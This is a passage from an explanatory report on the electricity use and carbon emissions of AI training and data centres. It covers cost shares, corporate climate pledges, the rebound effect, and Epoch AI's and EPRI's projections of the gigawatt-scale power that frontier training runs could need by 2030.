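These national figures are estimates, like those for single runs. Smith and colleagues multiplied the number of chips and servers shipped by assumptions about how heavily they are used. They lowered their earlier estimates for 2023 and 2024 after the count of shipped GPUs fell and industry experts told them that inference servers are idle much more than they had assumed. Measurements that would settle the figures are still missing. In 2022 Mytton reviewed 258 estimates of data-centre energy use and found only two reliable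 sources, one of them the Berkeley laboratory. He now finds that the historical estimates for the United States broadly agree.

Another way to measure growth is to count chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold worldwide by their maximum power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre. The result was about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW and well above the Netherlands' 19 GW. This assumes that all the chips run at maximum power at once. Running at 30 GW for a whole year would use about 263 TWh, more than half of the IEA's figure for all data centres worldwide. Actual use must be much lower, because many of the chips went into service during 2025 and most are idle part of the time.

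Patterson's forecast covered only training, so a rise in total energy doesn't refute it by itself, and nobody publishes a world total for training. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power of American AI servers in 2024. If the electricity used by AI-focused centres rose by 50% in 2025, training's share would have had to fall by a third that year for its energy use to stay level. They expect the share to fall to about 20% by 2030, which is far too slow to offset that growth. Cleaner electricity didn't make up for it either. Ostrovsky estimates that the share of data-centre energy from nonrenewable sources rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, as companies turned to gas turbines.

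### Did cheaper computation cause the growth?

Some researchers think that efficiency helped cause the growth. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. It requires the technology to become more efficient and demand to grow strongly when the price falls.

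If the energy needed to answer a question falls by a factor of ten and people ask five times as many questions, total energy use halves. If they instead ask 20 times as many, or start asking for things that take far more computation, total energy use rises.

The IEA's figures point towards the second outcome. It estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that applied to everything AI-focused data centres do, their 50% rise in electricity use would mean they did at least 15 times as much work in 2025 as the year before. The large providers reported only three times as many active users, so each user would account for about five times as much work. This estimate is rough, because those centres also train models and do other work whose energy use may not have fallen tenfold. It fits the IEA's observation that people increasingly use AI to generate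 video, reason through problems and carry out tasks as agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that rebound has become much stronger. They say demand for earlier digital services levelled off because people have only so many hours to watch videos or search the web, and earlier language models ran short of good training text. *Reasoning models*, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, have no such limit, because more computation allows longer reasoning when they run and more reinforcement learning when they train. Wiesner and colleagues conclude that developers would use even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency for more computation.

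They add that efficiency gains are running out, because chips are nearing physical limits and the best data centres have been stuck at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of around 1.1 for years. They want governments to cap AI's energy use, or tax it heavily enough that developers do only work that is worth the cost.

Their argument explains why falling energy per task is a poor guide to total energy use, but it is less convincing in treating reasoning models as the turning point. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Reasoning models appeared only in late 2024, so the supply of text had not done much to restrain that growth before then. They are right about power usage effectiveness (PUE), but the data don't yet show a slowdown in chip efficiency, which Epoch AI still estimates is improving by about 40% a year.

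Rebound is also hard to separate from other causes. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training computation since 2010 to higher spending, with AI development budgets rising two- to threefold a year. If developers had kept their budgets fixed and spent every saving on more computation, energy per run would have stayed roughly level, but it rose because they spent more. Some may have done so because cheaper computation made larger models worthwhile, which would be rebound. Others may have spent more because competitors did, or because larger models kept turning out better, and might have done so at any price they could afford. Wiesner and colleagues offer announcements of very large data centres as early evidence for their view, but the announcements fit all of these explanations.

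### How large is the total?

Sceptics of the alarm accept most of this growth but argue that the total is still modest. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Ostrovsky estimates that AI alone uses a few per cent of American electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting, and that data centres as a whole produce under 1% of global CO2 emissions. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

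Frontier training runs use a small share of data centres' electricity. Grok 4's training took 310 GWh, or 0.06% of what data centres used in 2025. The blogger Masley makes a similar case for GPT-4 in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*. He uses a deliberately high estimate of 15,000 tonnes of CO2, partly to cover failed runs. That is about what 1,050 Americans emit in a year, and the model served a very large number of people.

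The sceptics are right that the world total is small, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that chatting with an AI is a major part of their footprint. It doesn't answer the concern about growth. Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity, and at 17% growth a year their use will double in under four and a half years. The IEA expects it to roughly double by 2030. Growth is also very uneven between countries, so a small world total can still put a lot of pressure on particular grids. Oil & Gas 360's *Data Centers Drove Half of U.S. Power Demand Growth in 2025* (2026) reports that the IEA attributes about half of the increase in American electricity demand in 2025 to data centres.

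### Where the two forecasts went wrong

Thompson and colleagues were right that chips would not improve fast enough to absorb the growth in computation, but they misjudged how much companies would pay. Patterson and colleagues were right that a model of a given quality would become much cheaper to train, and that projecting future emissions from one year's hardware and methods was a mistake. Within 18 months of GPT-3, a model of the same quality could be trained with one-fourteenth of the carbon emissions, and the cost of equivalent results has kept falling since.

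Patterson and colleagues were wrong to expect the four practices to reduce total energy use. GLaM outperformed GPT-3 with a smaller footprint, but within four months Google followed it with PaLM, which took seven times as much computation to train, and Google was one of the companies best placed to follow the practices. Patterson and colleagues had explained machine learning's steady share of Google's energy use by saying that "everything has a budget", and budgets turned out to matter more than any of the four practices. They had helped to hold energy use down through 2021, and it rose when companies increased them.

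## Why did energy bills and carbon not limit the largest training runs?

Companies raised their AI budgets after 2021, and the cost of energy and carbon did little to hold them back. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, the electricity used for a frontier run rose about 240-fold and its estimated emissions about 280-fold. There are seven likely reasons why this did not stop developers:

- Electricity was a small part of the cost of a run, because most of the money went on chips.
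- Developers paid little or nothing for the carbon they emitted, and even a high price would have added only a few per cent.
- The early runs were tiny compared with what data centres already used.
- Developers could train wherever power was cheap or clean.
- Google and Microsoft had promised to cut their emissions by 2030, but they let the total rise instead of building less.
- No law capped the energy or carbon of a training run.
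- Developers expected larger models to earn more than they cost.

### Electricity as a share of the cost

GPT-3's 1,287 MWh would have cost about $154,000 at 12 cents per kWh, the average American price that Strubell and colleagues used in 2019. Their paper lists the cloud price of a V100, the chip used to train GPT-3, as 74 cents an hour if the provider could take it back at short notice and $2.48 an hour otherwise. At those prices, GPT-3's 3.55 million chip-hours would have cost between $2.6 million and $8.8 million. The rent covers the provider's electricity, so power would have made up about 2% to 6% of the cost. The share would be higher if OpenAI had a bulk discount.

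Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculated what a run costs a company that owns its chips. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its purchase price in value each year as better ones appear, charged each run for the value its chips lost while it lasted, and added the electricity. On average, accelerators made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Energy takes a larger share than in the rental calculation partly because owning the chips costs about half as much as renting them.

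Cottier and colleagues also counted the cost of experiments and staff for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's OPT. With these included, energy was 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the model, hardware was 47% to 64%, and research staff were 29% to 49%. Including experiments hardly changes the ratio of hardware to energy costs, because experiments use both.

Their method also gives lower totals, such as $30 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra's final run, which Stanford estimated at $192 million using rental prices. By this measure, no run they studied had cost nine figures, the level Pesenti ruled out in 2019, although the full cost of developing the largest models had reached that level.

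Epoch AI assumed that power for Grok 4 cost between 8 and 20 cents per kWh. At those prices, the 310 GWh would have cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the $490 million total. At the 12 cents used for GPT-3, it would have cost $37 million, or 8%.

Electricity's share of training costs has probably grown, but it is still small. Grok 4's training run used about 1.26 kWh per chip-hour, 3.5 times as much as GPT-3's, while the rental price of a leading chip was still around $2 an hour. Doubling the price of electricity from 12 to 24 cents per kWh would have raised the cost of the run by about 8%. Training costs have been rising 2.4-fold a year, so developers were already accepting an increase of that size every month. Doubling the cost of the run would have taken an extra $1.58 per kWh, about 13 times the original price.

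The electricity bill understates how much power matters to cost, because a chip that draws more power also needs more cooling and wiring. Patterson and colleagues cite data on four generations of Google's TPUs, in which the total cost of owning a chip, including cooling and its share of the building, rose almost exactly in line with its power. But larger chips both draw more power and cost more to make, so four data points can't show how much of the cost comes from power.

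Owners also lose money when their chips sit idle. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. At their rate of depreciation, it would lose about $220 million in value in the first year, or roughly $4 million a week. If energy made up the average 9% of the $40 million cost of GPT-4's training run, the electricity also cost about $4 million. A developer that delayed the run by a week to get cheaper power would have lost about as much as the electricity cost. Cottier and colleagues warn that developers might still struggle to secure enough power, even if it costs them little.

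### What a carbon price would have added

The United States has no national carbon price, so a developer training there usually pays nothing for the emissions from its electricity. The following table shows the effect of an assumed price of $100 per tonne, chosen to be high enough for a serious test.

| Run | Cost of the run | Emissions (tonnes) | Charge at $100 a tonne | Share of cost | Carbon price that would double the cost |
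|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $2.6–8.8 million | 552 | $55,000 | 0.6–2% | $4,800–16,000 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $40 million | 15,000 | $1.5 million | 4% | $2,700 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | 154,000 | $15.4 million | 3% | $3,200 |

The true carbon price needed to double GPT-4's training cost is probably higher, because the emissions figure is Masley's deliberately high estimate, which allows for failed runs, while the cost covers only the final run. For Grok 4, Stanford's lower estimate of 72,816 tonnes would raise the carbon price needed to $6,700 per tonne.

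These emissions exclude chip manufacturing. Adding Morand and colleagues' median share for manufacturing, 23%, would raise Grok 4's total to about 200,000 tonnes and lower the doubling price to about $2,450. At the top of their range, 58%, the doubling price would fall to about $1,300, still 13 times the assumed charge.

A carbon price would have given xAI a reason to look for cleaner power but little reason to train a smaller model. Burning gas emits 0.49 kg of CO2e per kWh, so a carbon price of $100 a tonne would add 4.9 cents to each kWh, raising the price of 12-cent electricity by about 40%. If xAI had trained Grok 4 on electricity as clean as that of the Oklahoma data centre where Google trained GLaM, the carbon charge would have fallen from $15.4 million to about $2.7 million.

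Some companies charge themselves for their carbon emissions. Microsoft has used such a fee to help pay for clean-energy purchases, a strategy that dates from 2012, according to its *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025). At $100 a tonne, a fee on the emissions from training GPT-3 would have come to only $55,000.

These calculations cover what a developer would have paid, which may be far less than the harm to the people Bender and colleagues worried about.

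### Small runs that could go anywhere

In 2020 a frontier training run used too little electricity to strain the company that hosted it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre, and Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) puts the company's electricity use in the year to June 2020 at 10.8 TWh. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, about what Microsoft used in an hour. The run drew 3.6 MW, or 0.3% of the company's average of about 1,200 MW, so Microsoft did not need new power stations to supply it.

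By 2025 this no longer held for every developer. Training Grok 4 used 310 GWh, as much electricity as Microsoft, whose use had more than tripled, consumed in three days. But xAI trained the model at a single site, Colossus in Memphis, and had no comparable collection of data centres to spread the load across.

Developers also had a wide choice of locations, because training doesn't require quick responses to users and can take place far from them. Patterson and colleagues point out that sending data long distances by optical fibre is cheaper and more efficient than sending electricity by power line. A cloud company can therefore build data centres where the grid is cleaner, as in Finland, or where it can buy clean power directly, as in Iowa.

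Moving a training run the size of Grok 4 from a site where electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour to one where it costs 8 cents would save $37 million. Moving it from gas power to Quebec's grid would cut its emissions from about 154,000 tonnes to about 6,000. A developer could cut its bill or its emissions this way without shrinking the model. xAI, however, used power that was slightly more carbon-intensive than the American average. Getting a large site running quickly seems to have mattered more to it than the emissions.

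### What happened to the climate pledges

Google and Microsoft set climate goals for 2030 at the start of the decade. Google aimed to halve its emissions from their 2019 level and to run on carbon-free electricity at every hour of the day. Microsoft aimed to become "carbon negative", removing more carbon from the air than it emits.

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 2019 | Year to June 2020 |
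| Latest year | 2025 | Year to June 2025 |
| Electricity use | About 3.5 times the starting level | 3.4 times the starting level |
| Total emissions, by the company's own measure | Up 81% | Up 58% |
| Goal for 2030 | Down 50% | Below zero, after removals |

Google's emissions rose 18% in 2025, the largest annual increase it has reported, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). ESG Dive reports an 81% rise since 2019. Google would now have to cut emissions by 72% in five years to reach its target, or about 23% a year.

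Microsoft's total emissions rose 25% in its latest year, more than Amazon's or Google's, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. Its climate plan depends on paying others to remove carbon, for instance by planting forests. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes 29 removal projects added in 2025, which the company expects to remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades. That averages about 1.5 million tonnes a year, compared with annual emissions of about 20 million.

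These totals already subtract the clean electricity that the companies bought. Company reports use the term *location-based* for gross emissions from electricity, worked out from the local grid, and *market-based* for net emissions. Microsoft's figures show how far apart the two can move:

| Microsoft, year to June | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (TWh) | 10.8 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
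| Gross emissions from purchased energy (million tonnes) | 4.3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Net emissions from purchased energy (million tonnes) | 0.46 | 0.26 | 2.7 |

Between 2020 and 2024, Microsoft's gross emissions from electricity more than doubled while its net emissions fell by 43%. A wind farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and the buyer counts a megawatt-hour of its own consumption as clean. Some companies sign long contracts that help developers finance new wind and solar farms. Others buy *unbundled* certificates, which are sold separately from the electricity, often by plants that would have run anyway. Both reduce the buyer's net emissions, but only the long contracts are likely to add much clean power to the grid.

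Microsoft stopped buying unbundled certificates from existing projects in 2025. Critics had long called the practice greenwashing (S&P Global, 2026). Microsoft's net emissions from electricity then rose tenfold in a year. Its gross emissions rose only 21%, so most of the jump came from the change in purchasing. The company said it preferred to spend its money on new clean power, even though its reported emissions would rise in the short term.

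The gap between Microsoft's gross and net emissions varied by region. In the year to June 2025, its gross emissions from energy it bought in North America were 6.3 million tonnes and its net emissions there were 1,232 tonnes. In Asia, where clean electricity is harder to buy, gross emissions were 3.1 million tonnes and net emissions were 2 million.

A net target therefore puts almost no pressure on any one training run. In the year to June 2020, Microsoft's net emissions from energy in North America were about 3.4% of its gross emissions from energy there. If GPT-3 trained there and received the average share of the company's clean-power purchases, its 552 tonnes would have counted as about 19 tonnes in Microsoft's accounts. Even the full 552 tonnes was 0.004% of Microsoft's total emissions that year.

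Google's accounts show a similar gap. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet, puts 2025 emissions from purchased energy at 15.1 million tonnes gross and 2.8 million net. Google's electricity use rose 37% that year, but its net emissions from electricity fell 3%. For the ninth year running, it bought as much renewable energy as it used. But only about 65% of its electricity was carbon-free when measured against the round-the-clock goal, because wind and solar farms don't always generate when and where a data centre needs power.

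Campaigners argue that the net figure misleads the public. A researcher at the Kairos Fellowship, an advocacy group that published *Google's Eco-Failures* (2025), told Computer Weekly that Google was using clean energy bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". Alphabet publishes both net and gross figures, but the criticism of the headline number is fair, because a fall in net emissions can easily give the impression that the data centres are using less fossil power.

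ESG Dive reports that the measure Google tracks against its 2030 target also excludes some purchased goods and services that Google considers peripheral, and subtracts certificates for part of its suppliers' electricity. Google's 2025 emissions were about 14 million tonnes on that measure, while Alphabet's full inventory adds up to 18.8 million, even with net figures for electricity.

Google's total emissions rose despite its clean-power purchases because suppliers produce about 80% of its remaining emissions, and supplier emissions rose 25% in 2025. In Brandt (2026), *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer attributes the increase to the scale of new AI infrastructure and to Asian suppliers on grids with too little clean power. Building data centres and making chips are now a bigger obstacle to Google's target than running them.

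Neither company formally abandoned its goal. Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* called carbon negativity "a marathon, not a sprint", and the company repeated the 2030 date a year later. Google began to describe its targets as "moonshots", and Brandt wrote that reaching them was "getting harder". According to Notebookcheck, Google also removed its net-zero pledge from a prominent place on its website but kept it in the appendix of an annual report.

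The pledges did affect where the electricity came from. Microsoft estimates that its emissions in its 2025 financial year would have been 34 million tonnes, not 20 million, without its carbon-free power purchases and three smaller measures. Google estimates that its footprint would have been five times larger without its efficiency work and clean energy. Both estimates come from the companies' own models and assume that they would otherwise have done nothing. They still suggest a substantial effect on emissions, but the data centres kept growing.

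### No legal cap, and high expected returns

A legal cap could have stopped a run that a price would not, since a company cannot pay to exceed a cap. No such law existed, and the critics of 2019 to 2021 did not ask for one. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document energy use but does not cap it, and Wiesner and colleagues did not propose capping AI's energy use until 2025.

Developers also expected to earn back much more than they spent on energy. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, according to Cottier and colleagues. Microsoft's accounts show that its energy costs were small relative to its revenue. Its electricity use per million dollars of revenue rose from 75 MWh in 2020 to 131 MWh in 2025, but at 12 cents per kWh, its electricity would still have cost only 1.6%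 of its 2025 revenue. A charge of $100 a tonne on its total reported emissions, including those of its suppliers, would have taken another 0.75% of revenue.

### Did the critics have an effect after all?

The critics may have made the largest training runs more efficient even if they did not limit them. Google's researchers did respond to the criticism. Patterson and colleagues wrote in a 2021 paper that they were working to add energy use to MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for machine-learning computers, and that Google had begun to consider emissions when choosing where and when to train large models.

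The same paper promoted *sparse* models, which use only a small part of the network for each piece of text. Google used 24 MWh to train one sparse model, GShard, and 179 MWh to train another, Switch Transformer, while GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh. The models did different jobs, so these figures are not directly comparable, but Patterson and colleagues concluded that a sparse model can match a dense one with less than a tenth of the energy.

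It is harder to credit the critics with these methods, because developers had started on them earlier and had other reasons to want them. The sparse design that GShard used dates from 2017, and by 2021 Google had spent seven years designing its own chips. Patterson and colleagues list a business reason for each saving. Faster training saves researchers' time, and better chips and efficient data centres save money. Clean-power purchases began early too. Microsoft's carbon fee dates from 2012, and Google has matched its annual electricity use with renewable energy since 2017.

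Decisions where saving carbon takes more money or time can help separate the influence of carbon from that of energy bills. A developer that still chooses the cleaner option is responding to something other than its bill. Microsoft did so when it gave up cheap certificates, although the pressure in that case came from critics of corporate climate accounting in general. xAI did the opposite when it trained Grok 4 with power from gas turbines.

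There is no clear sign that the criticism made energy per operation fall faster after 2019 than better chips alone would explain. Efficiency improved 45% a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, barely more than the 40% for leading chips, and the gap is well within the error of the estimates. This comparison would miss a modest effect, and it doesn't cover methods that reach the same quality with fewer operations.

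Training computation has grown more slowly since 2018 than in the years OpenAI measured. The price of chips is a simpler explanation for this than the influence of critics of large models. Hardware made up most of the cost of every run that Cottier and colleagues estimated, and, as Pesenti predicted, costs could not have kept rising tenfold a year. Developers faced a financial limit on how fast they could scale, but electricity was a minor part of it.

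No frontier developer is known to have cut back a planned model because of its emissions, or to have set a carbon budget for each project. Either would show that the criticism had worked, and the best evidence would be records of how developers chose the size of their runs. The critics had more influence in universities, where reviewers could ask authors to report how much computing they used and many researchers could not afford a frontier run anyway.

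## How much power would the largest training run need in 2030?

Electricity has been a small part of the cost of training, and the largest runs with public estimates drew little more than 100 MW. A run that drew several gigawatts would be harder to place because few sites have that much spare power. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2030 would draw about 6 GW if training computation kept growing about fourfold a year. By 2026 its estimate was closer to 10 GW, about eight times the capacity of the largest AI data centre now operating.

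### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts per chip, including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, for a total of 27 MW.

Llama took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run of 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹, or 5,000 times as many. Epoch AI expected power to grow far less than that, for three reasons:

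- **Better chips.** The number of operations per watt had risen 28% a year since 2010. Six more years at that rate would make chips about 4 times as efficient.
- **Lower precision.** Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so a switch would save a factor of 2.
- **Longer runs.** Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, which would make them 3 times as long by 2030. Llama's 72 days would become about 216, and a run that takes three times as long needs a third of the power.

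*5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208, and 208 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 GW*

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW. The largest aluminium smelters, among the most electricity-intensive plants in the world, draw about 1 GW.

### How far the answer moves

Each gain divides the total, so halving any one of them doubles the power needed. The growth rate of computation matters more because it compounds over about six years.

| Assumption changed | Power in 2030 |
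|---|---|
| None | 5.6 GW |
| Chips become 2 times as efficient, not 4 | 11 GW |
| Lower precision saves nothing | 11 GW |
| Runs become 1.5 times as long (108 days), not 3 | 11 GW |
| All three gains halved | 45 GW |
| Computation grows 5-fold a year | 22 GW |
| Computation grows 3.5-fold a year | 2.5 GW |
| Computation grows 3-fold a year | 1 GW |

A developer that kept its runs to about 100 days, about as long as GPT-4's training reportedly took, would therefore need about 12 GW, a little over twice the original figure. The forecast for 2030 depends mostly on how fast developers scale. If growth in computation slowed from fourfold to threefold, the same developer would need only about 2 GW.

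### How much power one developer could get

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single campus could draw 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its campus in Pennsylvania, and OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a site that would reach 5 GW by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be difficult. Epoch AI thought a single site was unlikely to get more than 10 GW, because all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster, might together have only about that much by 2030. Even with 5 GW, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take more than 300 days.

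A developer could get more by linking data centres in different regions. Epoch AI estimated how much in four steps:

1. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year they would have about 90 GW by 2030.
2. Ordinary computing would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI.
3. The developer with the most capacity might hold 33% of the AI share, and could put 80% of its own capacity into one run. Multiplying the two gives 26%.
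4. 26% of 30 GW is about 8 GW.

Epoch AI widened the 8 GW estimate to a range of 2 to 45 GW to allow for uncertainty in the growth rates and in current capacity.

The 80% comes from a rule of thumb, which assumes that a developer uses as much computation to serve each model as it used to train it, and that each year's model takes four times as much computation to train as the last. Training the new model then takes four times as much computation as serving the old one, or 80% of the total. If training computation only doubled each year, the share would be 67%.

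Developers are far below 26%. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing while it lasts. That would be about 5% of American capacity if half the world's AI chips were in the United States. The report concludes that training runs have room to grow faster than total AI computing capacity. The 26% is better read as an upper limit than as the share companies actually use.

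### Which limit would come first

Epoch AI also made similar estimates for chips, training data, and the time signals take to pass through the computation. Part of the training has to happen in sequence, so each step takes a minimum time no matter how many chips a developer adds.

| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
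| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first limit reached, followed by chips. The estimated ranges overlap so much that this order is a judgement. It also depends on the cautious assumption that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast in 2024. Epoch AI thought a developer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get considerably more power.

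### What the newer estimates say

In August 2025 Epoch AI redid the demand calculation with EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) starts from a frontier run of about 100 MW in early 2025 and applies three yearly growth rates:

- Computation grows 4.2-fold, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9.
- Hardware becomes 33% to 52% more efficient. The lower figure averages the record of 47 chips (26%) with that of nine leading ones (40%). The higher figure adds a switch to 8-bit numbers.
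- Runs become 10% to 20% longer, compared with 26% to 50% in the past.

Together, these factors would make power grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. EPRI and Epoch AI expected the length of runs to grow more slowly because, if a run is very long, a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. Earlier research put the limit at about 15 months.

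This forecast is as sensitive to its assumptions as the 2024 one. With middle values for efficiency and duration, 4.2-fold growth in computation gives about 9 GW at the start of 2030, while threefold growth gives less than 2 GW. EPRI also warns that the three rates affect one another. If runs cannot get longer, a developer might train a smaller model instead of finding more power, and a developer with more efficient chips might train a larger one. The forecast does not consider whether anyone could supply the power, and it leaves open who would pay. EPRI cites an estimate of $7 billion for xAI's Memphis cluster, and at the current pace a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions by 2030.

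By July 2026 Ostrovsky estimated that one run would need about 10 GW if the trend continued, and that all American AI data centres would need 100 GW. American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. A 10 GW run would take a tenth of Ostrovsky's total, while a 6 GW run would have taken a fifth of the 30 GW that the 2024 study expected for AI.

The largest sites now operating are far smaller. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the largest, with 1,246 MW. These figures cover computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%.

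In September Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six sites or expansions that had set a record since mid-2024, and found growth of 2.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7). The next two expected records, in late 2026 and early 2027, roughly follow that trend. The three due in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts, and the largest of them, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW that May. A line through the planned sites alone rises only 1.5-fold a year. If that pace lasted, the largest site would have about 4.4 GW at the start of 2030 and 6.5 GW at the end.

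Epoch AI calls the slowdown weak evidence at most, because it is based on five unfinished sites. Its power estimates for individual sites are also within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

A site's capacity does not show how much power a single run draws, because several users can share the site. Epoch AI lists three for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A 1 GW run is possible at such a site and would fit EPRI's forecast for 2028, but a developer would have to stop almost everything else there.

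### Training across linked sites

No site on Epoch AI's list comes close to 10 GW, so a run of that size would probably have to use several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) works through an example.

A model trains by processing a batch of text, working out how each parameter should change to reduce the errors, and making those changes. The list of changes is called the gradient. Under *data parallelism*, every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and all make the same update, so they need to communicate only once per batch.

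The example uses 23 sites between Illinois and Georgia, connected by a 4,800 km fibre network. Each site is beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, or word fragments. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training takes 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete each update within 4.8 seconds.

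Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than 5% to that, or about a quarter of a second. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradients takes most of the remaining time, even over links that carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds in total, so the run would last at most five days longer than at a single site. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

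The batch size is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI extrapolated its 1.1 billion tokens from research on how large a batch can get before the extra text stops helping. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used at most 63 million tokens per batch for its V3 model. The sites would process a batch that small in about 0.27 seconds, so an exchange of 0.22 seconds would nearly double the length of the run. Faster links could cut most of that delay, but not the 24 milliseconds of travel time.

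Companies have so far trained models across multiple sites only on a much smaller scale. Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's hypothetical model is about 200 times larger than Nvidia's.

The example also shows how much the 2024 projection depends on future hardware. With 2025 chips, 10 GW for 100 days provides 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the computation used for Grok 4 but only a quarter of 2 × 10²⁹. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 40 GW for 100 days or about 13 GW for 300 days.

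Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single sites for as long as they can find them, because linked sites have more points of failure and running fibre across state lines requires many permits. Above 10 GW, it expects developers to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes this as splitting one run into ten blocks, each at gigawatt scale.

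Some companies already have plans on that scale. According to EPRI, Anthropic predicted that frontier runs would need linked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, well ahead of the historical trend. Epoch AI projects that Stargate, OpenAI's programme of seven American sites, will pass 9 GW by 2029, but a single run would come near 10 GW only if it used all seven sites.

### Experiments and inference need power too

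No developer can give all its power to one run, because it also needs power to serve its users and test ideas for the next model. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power.

Reported splits between training and inference vary by company. OpenAI's projected computing budget for 2024 was $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, according to a press report that EPRI cites. Google said in 2022 that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy. At Facebook in the same year, inference used 70% of AI power capacity, training 20% and experiments 10%. The Google and Facebook figures predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to 2030.

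With an equal split, a developer that used 10 GW for training all year would need about 30 GW in total. Three such developers would use nearly all of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky projects for the whole United States. If the largest run lasted only a few months, a developer could instead temporarily move chips from its other work to that run.

The 2024 study relied on that kind of temporary shift when it assumed that a developer could put 80% of its capacity into one run. Over 100 days, such a run would use about 22% of the developer's computing for the year. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 used only 9.6% of its research and development computing, which excludes inference. Developers seem to concentrate their chips much less than the 2024 study allowed. They could concentrate them that much if they thought a very large run was worth delaying experiments or turning away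 paying users.

Inference and experiments are easier to move than a large training run. Answering users doesn't require tens of thousands of chips working in step, so a developer can do it at smaller sites and keep the largest site for training. Parts of training have also become easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems separately, and each attempt can run almost anywhere. If such work makes up most of a future run, the run could draw 10 GW across several sites without very fast links between them.

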